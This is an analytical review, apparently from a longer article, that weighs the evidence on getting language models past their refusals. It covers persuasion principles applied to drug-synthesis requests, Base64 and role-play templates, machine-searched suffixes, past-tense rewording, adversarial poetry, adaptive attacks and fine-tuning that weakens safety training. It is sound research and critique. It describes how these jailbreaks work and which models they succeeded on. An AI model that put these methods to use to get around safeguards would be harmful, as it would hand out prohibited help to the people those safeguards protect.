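The averages in the Wharton test don't show the large changes on some individual questions. An addition to the prompt raised accuracy on one question by 36 points and lowered it on another by 35. Some of this is probably chance. If the model gets a question right half the time and answers each version 25 times, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 14 points. A 36-point change is about two and a half standard errors, which is unremarkable for the largest of several hundred comparisons.

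An earlier report from the same group is better evidence that wording affects particular questions. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each question 100 times and compared "please" with "I order you". GPT-4o's scores on individual questions differed by up to 60 percentage points, with "please" doing better on some and the order on others. Differences that large are more than eight standard errors, but they balanced out over the whole set of questions.

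Suppose a user gets a wrong answer, asks again with the promise of a tip, and gets a right one. If the model answers that question correctly half the time, the tip will seem to work for half of the users who try it, even if it does nothing.

A more careful user might ask the same question 100 times with a tip and 100 times without it, and find a 30-point gain in accuracy that recurs whenever they repeat the test on that question. But the tip may not help with other questions overall, since it may lower accuracy on as many as it improves. A user who works on only one kind of problem might never discover this.

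The effect of emotional wording on individual questions may be partly predictable. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, 2026) put emotional sentences in front of questions from six benchmarks and found that any fixed emotion usually changed accuracy very little. They then trained a small model to choose an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using one emotion throughout. If this holds up, emotional wording could be useful to someone who builds such a selector, but the result doesn't support a general rule to tip or threaten.

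All of these experiments measured accuracy on questions that a model has no reason to refuse, so they can't show whether a tip or threat makes a model more likely to answer a harmful request. Citing them as proof that social pressure has no effect on safety training would be overgeneralising.

### Persuasion on GPT-4o mini

Members of the Wharton group tested refusals separately, together with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is known for a list of seven principles of persuasion:

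- authority: an expert supports the request
- commitment: the other party has already agreed to something smaller
- liking: the request comes with praise
- reciprocity: the request follows a favour
- scarcity: time or supply is short
- social proof: other people do the same
- unity: the two parties share an identity, such as family

In a preliminary study reported in *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied in 72.0% of those with a persuasive prompt and 33.3% of those with a control prompt. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each response complied, with a yes or no.

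The controls are the best feature of the design. For each persuasive prompt, the researchers wrote a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that left out or neutralised the persuasion principle. In both authority prompts, for instance, somebody had vouched for the request, and only that person's expertise differed. A difference in compliance within a pair should therefore come from the principle, not the extra text around the request.

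The results for the drug request show why a matched control matters. GPT-4o mini complied 99.6% of the time when the prompt praised the model, and 99.9% of the time in the matched control, which had a compliment that wasn't about the model, so the flattery added nothing. Comparing the flattery prompt only with the control for commitment, a plain request that succeeded 0.7% of the time, would wrongly suggest that flattery caused the high compliance.

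The 33.3% is an average over seven control wordings, whose rates ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% for the drug request alone. The rate for plain requests was lower, at about 10% across the two tasks.

The effect was smaller in the study's follow-ups. Across 70,000 conversations with three other insults and two other drugs, persuasion raised compliance by 28 percentage points instead of 39. The researchers also tested the larger GPT-4o on 49 combinations of request and persuasion principle. In 12, the model always complied with the control prompt, and in 10 it never complied with either the control or the persuasive prompt. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. If persuasion changed nothing in the other 22, its average effect across all 49 was about 6 percentage points.

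### Three reasoning models and 126,000 conversations

The main study followed in May 2026. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason step by step before answering. Each request asked how to make one of six regulated substances. The study ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven persuasion principles and two prompt versions, for a total of 126,000. The models complied in 51.3% of conversations with persuasion and 35.3% of those without it.

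The Wharton School's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, wrote that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds" of compliance. The raw rates give an odds ratio of about 1.9, and the probability of compliance rose by less than half.

Newer models often give part of an answer, so the judge, again a language model, scored compliance on three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance. An answer that named ingredients but left out key details, such as quantities, counted as partial compliance. Full compliance required a substantive method with specific figures. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the 35.3% as compliance "in some capacity", which seems to include partial answers. If so, the share of conversations that produced a full method must be lower. Like StrongREJECT's rubric, the scale doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

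Two people rated 70 of the conversations to check the judge, and its marks had a correlation of about 0.73 with theirs. That is reasonably good, but with a sample this small the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Seventy conversations spread over 42 combinations of model, principle and prompt version are also too few to show whether the judge erred equally often with and without persuasion.

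The effect varied a great deal between principles. The 2025 column in the table averages the insult and drug requests.

| Principle | Effect in 2025 (points) | Control, 2026 | Persuasive prompt, 2026 | Effect in 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | +90.3 | 47% | 83% | +36 |
| Unity | +34.5 | 23% | 45% | +22 |
| Social proof | +11.0 | 57% | 76% | +19 |
| Authority | +65.5 | 25% | 35% | +10 |
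| Scarcity | +50.5 | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Liking | +10.5 | 19% | 26% | +7 |
| Reciprocity | +8.6 | 24% | 31% | +7 |

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies, and without it the 2026 average falls from 16 points to about 12. The order of the other principles changed considerably. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, because the results depend heavily on how they worded each prompt. Individual results vary even more. In one case featured in Knowledge at Wharton's article, a unity prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance, an increase nearly three times the average effect of unity.

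The headline figures obscure the fact that some persuasive prompts in the table did worse than a plain request. In the published examples, the plain request is again the control for commitment, and it succeeded 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all succeeded less often. Each beat its own matched control, so the principle probably did have an effect, but the rest of the wording seems to have lowered compliance by more than the principle raised it.

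In 2025, by contrast, every persuasive prompt had outperformed the plain request. Matched controls are the right way to isolate the effect of a persuasion principle, but a study still needs the plain-request baseline.

### How general the effect is

Meincke and colleagues conclude that susceptibility to persuasion is "a property of LLMs as a class". They have good evidence that it isn't limited to one model, since compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The wider conclusion is harder to support, partly because of how they chose the requests.

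The researchers ran a pilot on a long list of regulated substances, then picked six for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, since persuasion can't raise a compliance rate of 100% and may not move a rate of zero. But it means the 16 points apply to borderline requests. If persuasion multiplied the odds by the same factor everywhere, a request that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 2% of the time. In the GPT-4o pilot, persuasion achieved nothing in 10 combinations, and the requests that developers worry about most are probably more like those.

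The study also tested a narrow group of models. It calls them frontier models, but all three were their developers' smaller, cheaper ones. It included no open-weight models and used only English prompts.

The 51.3% also calls for caution because the researchers had adapted their prompts to newer models. Two of them told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, "compliance rates plummet". In the scarcity prompts, they had to place the time pressure among dull details so it wouldn't look artificial. A user who tried obvious flattery or urgency might get a lower compliance rate than one who used no persuasion.

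It is also unclear how far the effect is social. The researchers suggest that models learn human responses to authority or kinship from their training text, and call this behaviour "parahuman". But some of the prompts also change what a reader would infer about the request, and the design doesn't separate this from social pressure. A question from a famous scientist or a relative may seem more innocent than the same question from a stranger, and a model that weighs likely intent would then refuse less often.

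*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) later tested another classic technique on a larger set of nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the door-in-the-face technique, a person makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for something smaller. The smaller requests in this experiment were 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. For comparison, Jordan also asked the same questions directly.

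The technique raised compliance by 14 to 37 points on four Claude models. It lowered compliance by 16 to 23 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no clear difference on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On the three models from the Wharton study, it either lowered compliance or made no clear difference. The largest gain was on Claude Opus 5, which is evidence against the assumption that persuasion works only on small models.

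This shows that a technique with decades of support in human research can have opposite effects on different language models. It doesn't refute the Wharton result, because door-in-the-face was not among the seven principles and a request for an opinion is much milder than one for a drug recipe. Jordan also tried the technique on six models, using requests from public benchmarks that each model refused some of the time. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points. The evidence supports the limited belief that some persuasive wording makes some models more likely to answer borderline requests, but researchers have to test which wording works on each model.

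## Prompts said to work on every model

Persuasive wording helped with some models and backfired with others. Other prompts are said to work on every model, and the papers that introduced them often call them "universal" or "transferable". These words have had several meanings, and a prompt can fit one meaning and still fail on most models.

### What "universal" and "transferable" mean

The word "universal" has an older use in research on image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that one barely visible change could make an image classifier mislabel most natural images. They called the change universal because it worked on many images, and separately found that it also worked on other classifiers.

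*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes universal attacks, which use the same added text for many different requests, from transferable attacks, which also work on models that weren't used to design them.

Later papers blurred the distinction. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) calls its attack "both universal and transferable" because it works on several independently trained models. "Universal" has a similar sense in the title of *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 25 models.

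Neither word implies that a prompt will keep working over time. A prompt that works on every model sold in July may fail on all their successors by December. Evidence that a prompt works on new requests is therefore weak evidence that it works on other models, and even weaker evidence that it will work on later ones.

### Encodings and role-play templates

In an encoding attack, the user writes the request in a code such as Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With a role-play template, the user asks the model to answer as a character who ignores the model's usual rules. One such template, AIM, was among the most popular on a jailbreak-sharing site in April 2023.

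Wei and colleagues tested both on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in the first half of 2023, using 32 requests. Yong and colleagues later ran some of the same attacks on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, for comparison with their translation attack. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

| Attack | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | GPT-4, 32 requests | GPT-4 (June), 520 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
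| Base64 | 38% | 34% | 0.19% |
| AIM template | 0% | 75% | 55.77% |
| Dictating how the reply begins | 0% | 22% | 2.50% |
| Banning the usual refusal phrases | 16% | 25% | 11.92% |
| Unchanged request | 0% | 3% | 0.96% |

The success rate of Base64 attacks on GPT-4 fell from 11 requests in 32 (34%) to one in 520 (0.2%). Scoring can't explain much of the drop, because Yong and colleagues used the same three labels as Wei and colleagues and marked 99.62% of the Base64 replies as refusals, which even a lenient annotator would not have counted as successes. The exact form of the attack could explain some of it, since the 34% is for a version in which both the request and the reply were encoded. Three simpler versions succeeded on 6% to 16% of requests, though even 6% is about 30 times the later rate.

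The most likely cause is a change in the model. Yong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may by then have had safeguards against this attack. The requests also differed. The 32 came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and the 520 came from AdvBench. Only testing both versions of the model on the same requests could separate the two causes.

The AIM template lasted better. Wei and colleagues had measured an 86% success rate on a larger set of 317 requests, so the later figure of 55.77% is about 30 points lower. Scoring is again unlikely to explain the drop, because nearly all the failures were plain refusals. The template was still the top-voted prompt on the same sharing site in September 2023, so OpenAI had not eliminated it despite months of publicity.

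Neither attack worked on every model even in early 2023. AIM succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on none to Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude refused even a harmless question when it came inside one of these templates. Base64 worked on Claude but on only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5, where 91% of the replies were unclear because the model couldn't decode the text. A model can thus resist a prompt because its developer trained it to, or because it isn't capable enough to follow the prompt. In the second case, a more capable successor may be easier to attack.

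### Machine-searched suffixes

A machine-searched suffix is a string of text, often meaningless to a person, that a program builds by trial and error to get a model to begin its reply by agreeing. Zou and colleagues ran the search on open-weight models because it requires access to a model's internal calculations.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" gives strong evidence that one suffix can work across many requests. For each model, a separate search on 25 requests produced one suffix, which was then tested on 100 new requests. It worked on 98% of the new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Llama 2-7B.

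The suffixes transferred less consistently to other models. The team made three short suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco models, and a fourth by joining the three. They tested these on 388 requests to commercial models they had not used in the search.

| Model | Unchanged request | Best short suffix | Joined suffix | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
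| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures come from the last column, where the attacker gets up to four tries per request. For PaLM 2, a Google model, Zou and colleagues also collected eight responses to each prompt, so the 66.0% reflects up to 32 tries. No suffix did best on every model. The joined suffix did much better than the short ones on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret such a long string.

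The headline success rates also vary within the paper. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. A later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the detailed results give 86.6% and 46.9%. A reader who remembers only the introduction could easily think the suffixes worked on GPT-4 almost twice as often as the detailed results show.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the suffixes transferred partly because the models were related, and there is less reason to expect them to work on unrelated models. The results for Claude 2 fit this explanation, but those for Claude 1 don't fit very well.

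Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer more widely by making new suffixes with the same search method and trying them on 13 open-weight models. They identified harmful answers with a classifier instead of keyword matching, and measured the rise in harmful answers when a suffix was added to a request. The suffixes worked on some models, but the average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

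The models that resisted best had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, while the weaker ones had mostly imitated good answers. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 also learned from comparisons, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of prompts to it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, but note that OpenAI may have patched its models without announcing it.

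They also write that their results do not contradict Zou and colleagues' data. They dispute the belief that the search reliably produces suffixes that work on most models, but they don't claim that no such suffix exists. Their results even support universality in the older sense, in which a suffix works for many requests. When a suffix worked on one of the weaker models, it usually also worked on new requests drawn from five test sets. The paper's earlier title was right about transfer across models, but misleading to anyone who takes "universal" in the older sense. The paper now has a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

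By 2024, the suffixes were failing on newer models. Souly and colleagues found two versions of the attack effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Suffixes that Andriushchenko and Flammarion made on Vicuna for individual requests worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Both teams suspect that developers had trained the newer models against such suffixes. That is plausible, but GPT-4o also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and poor transfer between unlike models could produce the same result without such training.

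### Rewording in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded harmful requests as questions about how people had done those things in the past. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests, and counted an attack as successful if any rewording got a harmful reply. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 88%, compared with 1% for the direct requests.

The 88% depends on the number of attempts and the judge model. A single rewording succeeded on 57% of requests, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 1%. With 20 rewordings and a different judge, the rate was 65%. The success rate also varied between models, from 27% on Llama 3 8B to 98% on R2D2. Llama 3 was the only target with a system prompt that encouraged refusals, so the prompt may partly explain its low rate.

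Questions about the future also succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o, again with 20 tries, so some of the effect did not depend on the past tense. Many of the original requests were orders to produce something. Turning an order into a general question may make it look more innocent in any tense, but it may also lead to a less useful answer. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, the success rates were 78% and 84% according to the judge, but many of the replies contained only general information.

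They also showed that a developer could remove the weakness. When examples of refusing past-tense requests made up 5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's additional training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. However, the model also refused 22% of borderline but acceptable requests, up from 3%. When the examples made up 2% of the data, the attack still worked on 24% of requests, and wrong refusals rose only to 6%.

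Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, reported that the trick still worked in late 2025. They wrote 60 requests based on crimes and scams in Nigeria, put each into several tenses in English and Hausa, and sent each version once to each of three leading models. Across both languages, past-tense requests succeeded 84.4% of the time. The table compares the English results with two of the 2024 results.

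| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 test, 20 rewordings) | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024 test, 20 rewordings) | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025 test, one try) | 38.3% | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025 test, one try) | 73.3% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025 test, one try) | 60.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% |

The past-tense rates look much the same as GPT-4o's in 2024, but the rates for direct requests are higher. The models in the newer test answered many of the harmful requests without any rewording, which is unusual. On 1,200 ordinary test requests in the poetry study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers about 1% and 2% of the time. Some of Said and Sani's requests are about cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters, which developers may not train their models to refuse as firmly as requests about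 weapons or malware. It is also possible, as Said and Sani argue, that safety training neglects harms specific to West Africa.

In English, the past tense added 45 points on GPT-5.1, 25 on Claude Opus 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 60 requests, but all three models showed an increase. The responses were judged by a Gemini model, which agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of 270 responses. Its mistakes are unlikely to explain gains this large. The study is good evidence that past-tense wording still makes leading models more willing to answer requests they only sometimes refuse. It can't show whether the wording still works on requests they almost always refuse, such as most of those in the 2024 test.

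Said and Sani also found that GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 70% of direct requests in Hausa and 38% in English, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were slightly safer in Hausa. In the later tests of rare languages, OpenAI's models showed no such gap in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, but that result may not extend to every language or every kind of request.

### Poetry

Bisconti and colleagues recently claimed that rewriting a harmful request as verse gets past the safeguards of language models in general. They wrote 20 such poems in English and Italian and sent them to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe.

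Results varied widely around that average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, GPT-5 nano to none, GPT-5 mini to one, and GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to two each. The written analysis understates this variation by giving a range of 45–55% for Anthropic's models, whose listed rates are 10%, 35% and 45%. The main results also don't include prose versions of the same 20 requests, so readers can't tell from them how much the verse increased unsafe replies.

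In a larger experiment, DeepSeek-R1 turned 1,200 English test requests into verse, and each model received every request once in prose and once in verse. The average rate of unsafe replies rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse. Both versions had the same number of attempts, so repetition can't explain the rise.

| Company | Prose | Verse | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% | +3.12 |
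| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% | +6.95 |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% | +23.11 |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% | +38.19 |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% | +56.91 |
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% | +62.15 |

The rate rose for 24 of the 25 models, though the change for GPT-5 nano was small enough to be chance. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, a drop of more than three standard errors if one treats the replies as independent, so verse seems to have made that model safer. The results support the claim that poetry weakened refusals in most models of late 2025, drastically in some, but not the claim that it was a universal jailbreak.

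The abstract's most quoted figure is that verse was "up to 18 times" as successful as prose. It seems to come from one model, Qwen3-Max, whose success rate rose from 2.93% with prose to 55.44% with verse. The ratio of the overall averages is about five, and the figure in the paper's introduction is "up to three times".

The scoring is harder to assess. Three models judged every reply by majority vote, and all three were also among the 25 targets. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verse. A reply could count as unsafe for going along with the request, even if it contained no usable instructions. People labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 replies, and the paper reports "strong agreement" with the judges without giving a number.

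Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, because their judges found fewer unsafe replies to the prose requests than the benchmark's own evaluation had. But judges that undercount unsafe replies to prose may still overcount them for verse, where a reply can discuss a metaphor without helping anyone. Having people label the replies to prose and verse separately would settle this. Judge errors could plausibly create a gap of a few points, like Anthropic's, but hardly one of 60.

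Outsiders can't check the hand-written poems because the team withheld them for safety and published only a harmless example about baking. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, objects to the withholding and to the use of models as both writers and judges. He also notes that the study doesn't separate metre, rhyme and figures of speech, so the cause could be unusual language in general. When he published in December 2025, nobody had independently replicated the result.

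Follow-up work has mostly addressed how the attack works. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), by much of the same team, extends the method to stories and repeats the claim that poetry can "reliably bypass safety mechanisms across models". *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for the attack to succeed. The models' attention patterns distinguished poems from prose but did not reliably indicate whether the reply would be safe. These findings support Queiroz's suspicion that poetry is only one of many unusual styles that can have this effect. The paper also repeats the eighteenfold figure, describing it as a result "across major model providers".

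### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

A developer who knows a fixed prompt can train against it, because the prompt stays the same whatever the model replies. An adaptive attacker, however, changes the prompt after each refusal. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these four cases that jailbreaks are less of a threat than people think, even though the prompts fail on some models and often stop working on later ones.

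The role-play templates that worked on GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, but the model was still vulnerable to other attacks. For each of Wei and colleagues' 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried succeeded. Zou and colleagues saw something similar on GPT-3.5. When their suffixes failed on a request, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording it, and nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded.

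Souly and colleagues tested 37 methods on 313 requests and scored the responses with their rubric instead of keyword matching. Most methods did poorly. The most effective ones used one model to rewrite requests for another, either revising them until the target gave a useful answer or adding persuasion. Picking the best method for each request gave an average score of at least 0.95 out of 1 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B.

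That 0.95 is probably too high, because choosing the best of 37 scores also selects the judge's mistakes. In the validation study, harmless replies received an average score of 0.039. In the worst case, 3.9% of harmless replies got full marks. About 77% of requests would then show at least one false success in 37 independent tries. This kind of selection has much less effect on the measured strength of the individual rewriting methods.

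An attacker may not need a clever prompt. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each, and their rubric judge marked at least one reply as successful for half of the requests. In their main test, the same model had answered none. Some of the replies were incoherent, and nobody has checked the judge against human labels, so the true rate could well be lower.

When a famous prompt fails, the model therefore probably resists that prompt, but the failure is poor evidence that it would resist someone who keeps trying. The results for adaptive attacks in this section come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and some newer models hold up much better. In FAR.AI's 2026 test of four leading models, two withstood the attacks.

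## The belief that refusals are shallow and easily undone

According to one folk belief, refusals are brittle because safety training only adds a thin layer over a system that would otherwise help with anything. This belief mixes four claims: harmless further training weakens refusals, safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a response, refusals depend on a single direction in the model's internal activations, and a model that refuses once may comply if asked again.

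The claims that refusals can be undone by retraining a model, by changing its internal activity, or by asking again come from different experiments and matter for different people. Anyone can ask again, but changing a model's internal activity requires its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and retraining it requires either the weights or access to a developer's training service.

### Further training on harmless data

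Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, usually to adapt it to a particular job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For comparison, they trained both models on a few harmful examples. They sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that got a 5.

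| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 2-7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2-7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2-7B | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |

The starting rates differ because each data set had its own system prompt. The study is best known for showing that GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training could be undone for less than $0.20, but that figure is for the harmful examples. Harmless data had a much smaller effect, though it is still worrying because a company could weaken its model without knowing it.

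Later papers sometimes leave out the difference in degree. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, write that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety". Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested that belief in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* and blame much of the damage on poor training choices. Qi and colleagues had already noticed that harm increased when each training step changed the model more or used fewer examples. When Kim and colleagues varied these settings while fine-tuning Llama 2-7B on Dolly, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 15.96% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.62% with the best settings. Averaging the model's parameters during training, which keeps them closer to the originals, lowered it to 2.70%.

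Kim and colleagues describe this as a reduction from the 16% "originally stated", but their 15.96% is close to the 16.1% in the table above only by coincidence. The older figure comes from training on Alpaca, with GPT-4 as the judge, while theirs comes from training on Dolly, with keyword matching and different requests. Elsewhere, better settings helped less and did not eliminate the problem. With the best settings, the rate after training on Alpaca was still 8.08%. On two other small models trained on Dolly, it fell from 63.46% to 13.27% (Qwen 2.5-3B) and from 49.04% to 18.27% (Phi-3).

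The effect of fine-tuning on refusals also depends on the text around the training examples. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-7B on school mathematics problems. When they included Meta's recommended safety instructions in both training and testing, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 18.08%. When they included the instructions only in testing, it was 1.08%, though the share of mathematics problems solved fell modestly, from 33.5% to 30.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern, with attack success rates of 27.00% and 4.50%.

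Perhaps safety instructions do harm during training because the model learns to give plain, helpful answers whenever it sees that wording, but Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the effect is limited. They also found that training on harmless data did no damage in one case, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate fell from 27.25% to 22.75% with no safety instructions at either stage.

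These rates depend heavily on the requests. Lyu and colleagues measured the 18.08% on 400 requests they wrote in four categories that fine-tuned models often fail to refuse. On AdvBench, the same model had an attack success rate of 0.32%.

The choice of benchmark probably explains an apparent conflict over another data set. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on ORCA, a collection of detailed explanations, and found that the attack success rate stayed at or near 0% on AdvBench. They took this as evidence that some harmless data is safe to train on. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on OpenOrca, a closely related collection, and got 36.25% on a different benchmark. Their model also scored only 2.12% on AdvBench, so ORCA may be less safe than Kim and colleagues' result suggested.

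The effect also varies between models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama 2-7B and Gemma 1.1-7B on the same data and tested them the same way.

| Training data | Llama 2-7B, before | Llama 2-7B, after | Gemma 1.1-7B, before | Gemma 1.1-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
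| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 1.8% | 81.6% |

Harmful examples broke both Llama 2 and Gemma, but harmless data seriously damaged only Llama 2. Anyone who had tested harmless data only on Gemma would hardly have noticed a problem. Much of the evidence for the general belief comes from Llama 2. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) later replicated the effect on that model and also found it on Mistral-7B.

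Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, replicated the effect on Llama 3.2-1B and another version of Mistral-7B. They trained each model on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and harmful answers increased substantially in all four combinations. The size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, two runs that differed only in the seed gave harmful answers to 73% and 82% of requests.

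As a control, they also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage, so the content or style of the new answers seems to matter more than further training itself. The amount of data probably matters too. In a control test in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples only lowered a model's safety score from 1.01 to 1.00.

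In a larger test, the same group fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on five harmless data sets and sent them 1,840 unsafe requests (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). They chose the version of each model that was best at its new task, as a company would. Training on school mathematics raised the rate of harmful answers by about two percentage points on the two Llama models, hardly changed it on Qwen3-8B, and lowered it from 27.0% to 8.5% on Qwen3-4B.

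Scoring errors caused some of the more alarming results. Qwen3-4B's harmful rate appeared to rise to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions, but the model had mostly learned to reply with a single letter. The judge, a classifier called Llama Guard 3, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The choice of requests could also change the direction of an effect. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of requests and less safe on another.

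*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety on Llama 3.1-8B after mathematics training, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a small one. Both results could be right, because the measured loss depends heavily on the training settings and the requests used to test the model.

The belief therefore holds for deliberate training on harmful examples, which removed most refusals from every model in these comparisons. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, but the effect ranges from severe to none, and sometimes such training improves safety. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to how much harmless training would weaken refusals in the largest current models.

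### The first few words of a response

A 2024 study by Qi and colleagues tested whether safety training changes a model's behaviour throughout a response or mainly at the start. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions, which had only learned to predict text. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful request, followed by a harmful answer taken from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer, they compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to every possible next token.

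The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the trained model's probability for token x, q(x) is the base model's, and the sum covers all tokens. D is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical for every token.

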